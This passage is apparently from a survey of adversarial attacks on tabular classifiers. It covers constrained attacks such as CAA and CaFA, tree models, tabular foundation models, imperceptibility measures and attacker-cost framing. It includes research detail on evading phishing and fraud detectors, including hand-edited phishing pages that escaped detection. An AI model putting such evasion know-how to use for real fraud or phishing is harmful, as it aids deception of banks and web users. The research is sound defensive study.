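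Kireev and colleagues therefore tried adversarial training on these two datasets. On the home loan data, training with the same budget for every row gave little protection against an attacker who spends more on valuable rows, and sometimes increased that attacker's profit. Training with a larger budget for more valuable rows protected against both this attacker and one with the same budget for every row.

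To keep the problem simple, they avoided columns that depend on one another. The debt-to-income ratio would have been outside their experiments.

### Rules between columns

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) requires an altered row to obey four kinds of rule. Immutability rules list the columns that the attacker can't change, and boundary rules set minimum and maximum values for the others. Type rules state which columns hold whole numbers or categories. Relationship rules connect columns, as in "ratio = debt / income". A small formal language expresses all of these with arithmetic, comparisons, "and" and "or". The permitted set S(x) contains every row that lies within an L_2 ball and obeys all the rules.

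An earlier attack, from 2021, added the rules to projected gradient descent by subtracting a penalty from the loss. The penalty is zero if the row obeys a rule and otherwise measures how far the row is from obeying it. For the ratio in the loan example, it could be |0.40 − 0.375| = 0.025. The attack seldom produced rows that both fooled the model and obeyed the rules.

Simonetto and colleagues improved it with the adaptive step size from AutoAttack, a second, random starting point, and momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next. After each step, their version also recalculates any column that a rule determines exactly. In the loan example, this repair would change the ratio from 0.40 to 0.375.

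They compared three gradient attacks on five neural networks and four datasets, counting only feasible rows as successes. LowProFool succeeded on 3 rows and the 2021 attack on 132. The improved attack succeeded on all of these and on 6,597 more. LowProFool was not designed to obey feasibility rules, but its near-total failure shows that an attack's success without such rules is little evidence that it can produce feasible rows.

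The full Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) runs the improved gradient attack first, then uses an evolutionary search, MOEVA, on the rows where it failed. MOEVA breeds a population of altered rows, favouring those with a low probability for the correct class, a small distance from the original and few broken rules.

The table shows some of the results with an L_2 budget of 0.5. The figures cover only data rows in the class the attacker wants to escape, such as phishing sites or loans that the bank should refuse. The task for the hospital data is to predict which intensive-care patients will die.

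| Data | Network | Unaltered | Gradient attack | MOEVA | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | TabTransformer | 69.5% | 27.1% | 10.7% | 7.9% |
| Loans | STG | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Phishing sites | RLN | 94.4% | 12.6% | 23.6% | 10.8% |
| Intensive care | TabNet | 79.7% | 10.2% | 13.9% | 5.3% |
| Botnet traffic | TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Botnet traffic | STG | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |

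The gradient attack never succeeded on the botnet data, which has 360 rules, but MOEVA fooled TabNet there every time. Two other networks kept 94% and 41% accuracy under the standard attack, then fell to zero when MOEVA ran for ten times as many iterations. STG and TabTransformer still resisted.

Adversarial training raised one network's accuracy under attack on the loan data from 0% to 63%. But because the test covers only one class, a network can also improve its score by assigning more rows to that class. After adversarial training, TabNet identified 98.4% of the patients who died, up from 79.7%, though it may also have raised more false alarms. On the loan data, TabNet no longer identified any of the loans the bank should refuse.

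### Rules mined from the data

The rules for CAA have to be written by hand. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) extracts rules automatically from the training data in the form of denial constraints, which list conditions that cannot all hold together. One such constraint might forbid a web page on which 100% of the links are empty but 20% lead to other sites. Each constraint may have a few exceptions, because a single faulty record would otherwise rule out a useful one.

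A good set of rules accepts genuine rows and rejects impossible ones. Ben-Tov and colleagues measured both on a bank's customer data, using rows they had deliberately made inconsistent.

| Rules | Genuine rows accepted | Inconsistent rows rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.1% | 7.1% |
| 5,000 | 88.3% | 75.1% |
| 3.5 million | 14.4% | 100% |

The chosen set of 5,000 mined rules rejects about one in eight genuine customers, so a row can break a rule and still be possible.

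CaFA then attacks in three stages:

1. It runs a version of projected gradient descent that scales each step to the column's range, rounds whole numbers and always selects exactly one category.
2. It reduces the number of changed columns by freezing them one at a time, as Carlini and Wagner's L_0 attack does with pixels.
3. If the row breaks a mined rule, a logic solver looks for new values for some of the columns that satisfy every rule. CaFA lets the solver change as few columns as possible, since each further change might restore the correct answer.

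The table compares plain projected gradient descent with CaFA on simple neural networks. The CaFA figures are for the version without the second stage, which gave similar or slightly higher success rates.

| Data | Plain attack: fools the network | Plain attack: also obeys the rules | CaFA: fools the network and obeys the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing sites | 100% | 0.3% | 67.0% |
| Bank customers | 100% | 4.9% | 28.4% |
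| Income survey | 100% | 3.5% | 32.5% |

The plain attack could change the data by a practically unlimited amount, which helps to explain why it always fooled the networks and why it broke so many rules. CaFA could change numerical columns by at most a thirtieth of their range. Its success rate also depended on how strict the rules were, falling on the bank data from about 78% with a weak set of rules to about 30% with a much better one.

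An earlier study by Sheatsley and colleagues had concluded that such rules make models considerably more robust. On phishing data with the same kind of rules, their best attack succeeded 60% of the time and CaFA succeeded 87.6% of the time, so some of the apparent robustness came from weak attacks.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also tested whether the altered rows could become real web pages. They took 11 phishing sites from a public archive and edited the pages by hand to match CaFA's output. This worked for up to six sites. For one site, they made the address one character longer but with one fewer digit, and added an email command to code that never runs. The page looked and worked as before, but the detector no longer flagged it.

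The mined rules did not help in this test. Limiting the number of changed columns without using the rules produced at least as many workable pages, because the rules did not cover subtle relationships, such as those between the shares of different kinds of link. Changing fewer columns is less likely to break a relationship that nobody has written down.

### Decision trees

Many classifiers for tables use decision trees instead of neural networks. A tree applies a series of tests, such as whether an applicant's income is above $42,000. Its output is constant between thresholds, so the gradient there is zero and doesn't show an attacker how to change the input. But another $11 could reverse the decision for an applicant who earns $41,990. A random forest combines the votes of many trees, while XGBoost adds up the outputs of trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones.

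The thresholds divide the space of possible rows into boxes, and the model's prediction is constant within each box. An attacker has to find the nearest box with a different prediction. Kantchelian and colleagues wrote this as an optimization problem in which some unknowns are whole numbers. A standard solver can handle it, though large models may take a long time.

Other researchers simplify the problem by limiting the change to each column separately, as an L_∞ ball does. Kireev and colleagues object that these limits do not reflect an attacker's total spending. With a limit of $100 per column, for example, an attacker who changes five columns could spend $500.

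Attacks that use only the model's scores, such as the graph search and MOEVA, do not need a gradient. Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, tested tree models in this way, using data and trained networks from TabularBench, a benchmark that measures robustness with CAA. The gradient part of CAA does not apply to trees, so the attack used only MOEVA. XGBoost's accuracy on the loan data fell from 67.9% to 10.3%, and a random forest retained 27.5%, so having no gradient gave neither model much protection.

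### Foundation models for tables

TabPFNv2 and TabICL are tabular foundation models, pretrained on large numbers of artificial tables. To classify a new row, the user supplies labelled rows from the same table as context. The model compares the new row with these labelled rows and predicts its label without further training.

Djilani and colleagues assume the attacker can see the weights and the context but can change only the new row. The table gives accuracy before and after CAA, again only on the class the attacker wants to escape.

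| Model | Loans | Phishing sites | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| STG (neural network) | 66.0% / 52.6% | 93.3% / 56.9% | 77.6% / 63.6% |
| Random forest | 64.6% / 27.5% | 95.9% / 48.3% | 49.3% / 11.0% |
| XGBoost | 67.9% / 10.3% | 97.4% / 16.3% | 80.4% / 35.7% |
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% / 9.0% | 97.1% / 25.2% | 70.7% / 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% / 10.2% | 96.7% / 20.2% | 75.5% / 30.5% |

The foundation models were about as easy to fool as XGBoost and much easier to fool than STG. An attacker did not always need access to them. On the loan data, examples made for VIME, another neural network, reduced TabPFNv2's accuracy to 9.9%, almost as low as the direct attack did.

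Attacks transferred better when the attacker knew more of the target's context. On the loan data, the target's accuracy fell to 46.0% when the attacker used a copy of TabPFNv2 with a tenth of that context, and to 9.2% when the copy had all of it. On the intensive-care data the difference was small, at 36.9% against 30.8%.

Changing the context can also help defend the model. Djilani and colleagues replaced context rows with adversarial versions, keeping the correct labels and leaving the model's weights unchanged. This raised TabPFNv2's accuracy under CAA from 9.0% to 41.2% on loans and from 25.2% to 69.4% on phishing sites, with little effect on unaltered rows. Adversarial training of the weights raised it to only 12.0% and 31.2%. But when they generated the new context rows with the gradient attack alone, accuracy under attack was just 14.7% on loans and 25.9% on phishing sites, so the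 defence depended on using a strong attack to generate them.

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares TabPFN with XGBoost on 49 datasets under conditions that include poisoned data and transformed columns. TabPFN had the higher average score in every condition. These results do not contradict those under CAA, because testing on poisoned or distorted data is different from testing against evasion.

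### What a reviewer might notice

He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, proposed seven properties for judging whether a change to a table is imperceptible.

| Property | Question | In the loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | How far is the row from the original? | The L_1, L_2 or L_∞ norm of the change |
| Sparsity | How many columns changed? | All six |
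| Deviation | Does the change fit the usual pattern of the data? | Income rises while debt falls |
| Sensitivity | Did a column that normally varies little change a lot? | Each change divided by its column's spread |
| Immutability | Did a fixed column change? | Age, if the table included it |
| Feasibility | Is every value valid? | 2.3 accounts is not |
| Interdependency | Do related columns still agree? | The ratio is wrong |

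Deviation uses the Mahalanobis distance, √(δV⁻¹δᵀ), where V is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each column varies and how the columns vary together. Suppose two columns each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, as income and credit limit might. Raising both by 1 and raising one by 1 while lowering the other by 1 have the same L_2 norm, about 1.4, but the Mahalanobis distance is about 1.0 for the first change and 4.5 for the second.

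*TabAttackBench* used the four numerical properties, from proximity to sensitivity, to evaluate five image attacks on 11 datasets. On an income survey, the L_∞ attacks turned almost every row into a statistical outlier. Depending on the model, Carlini and Wagner's attack did this to 14% to 34% of rows, and DeepFool to 20% to 46%. DeepFool had the best overall balance between success and imperceptibility, while Carlini and Wagner's attack often made changes too small to fool the model.

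The comparison puts the L_∞ attacks at a disadvantage, because they had a fixed budget of 0.3 and tended to use it even when a smaller change would have worked. He et al. chose this budget because success rates usually stopped rising there. The benchmark also doesn't check relationships between columns, so a row that scores well may still be impossible. When the target was a neural network, most of the attacks left categorical columns almost unchanged. This made their changes look sparser but didn't show that they could handle mixed data.

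Against one transformer, the success rate of an attack using repeated gradient sign steps fell as the perturbation budget grew, on one dataset from 100% to about 40%. Such a drop is a sign that the attack's search is failing, and smaller steps and more iterations fixed the problem.

Attackers can also use a generative model to keep altered rows close to real data. In work that He and colleagues describe, Zhou and colleagues use a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce rows with the same statistical properties as the original table. This should make outliers rarer, but a typical-looking row can still contain a slightly wrong ratio.

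### Imperceptibility, feasibility or cost

Kireev and colleagues argue that imperceptibility is often irrelevant to tables. A fraudster who gets a $2,000 payment past an automatic detector has succeeded even if a person would have noticed the change. Simonetto and colleagues reply that people check some decisions, as in work on credit scoring with a major bank, and can stop an attack that looks wrong. They also observe that nobody had compared the main definitions of imperceptibility for tables or tested them on people.

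Kireev and colleagues' framework can include the risk of being caught. If a fraud is worth $2,000, costs $50 to disguise and has a 10% chance of discovery, the expected profit is 0.9 × $2,000 − $50 = $1,750. Imperceptibility then matters to the extent that it affects profit. These numbers are hard to find, but a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs. A model that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs.

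Feasibility is less controversial, because an impossible row can't be a real application or payment. Kireev and colleagues require it too. Cost and imperceptibility then determine which feasible changes an attacker would choose.

But they do not require the correct label to stay the same, because they count any affordable change that achieves the attacker's goal as a threat. For loans, this treats two different cases alike. An applicant who really pays off $2,000 of debt may have become a safer borrower, and the bank may be right to approve the loan. An applicant who lies about paying it off is as risky as before, so approval is a mistake. The altered row is the same in both cases, so no measure of the distance between rows can distinguish them.
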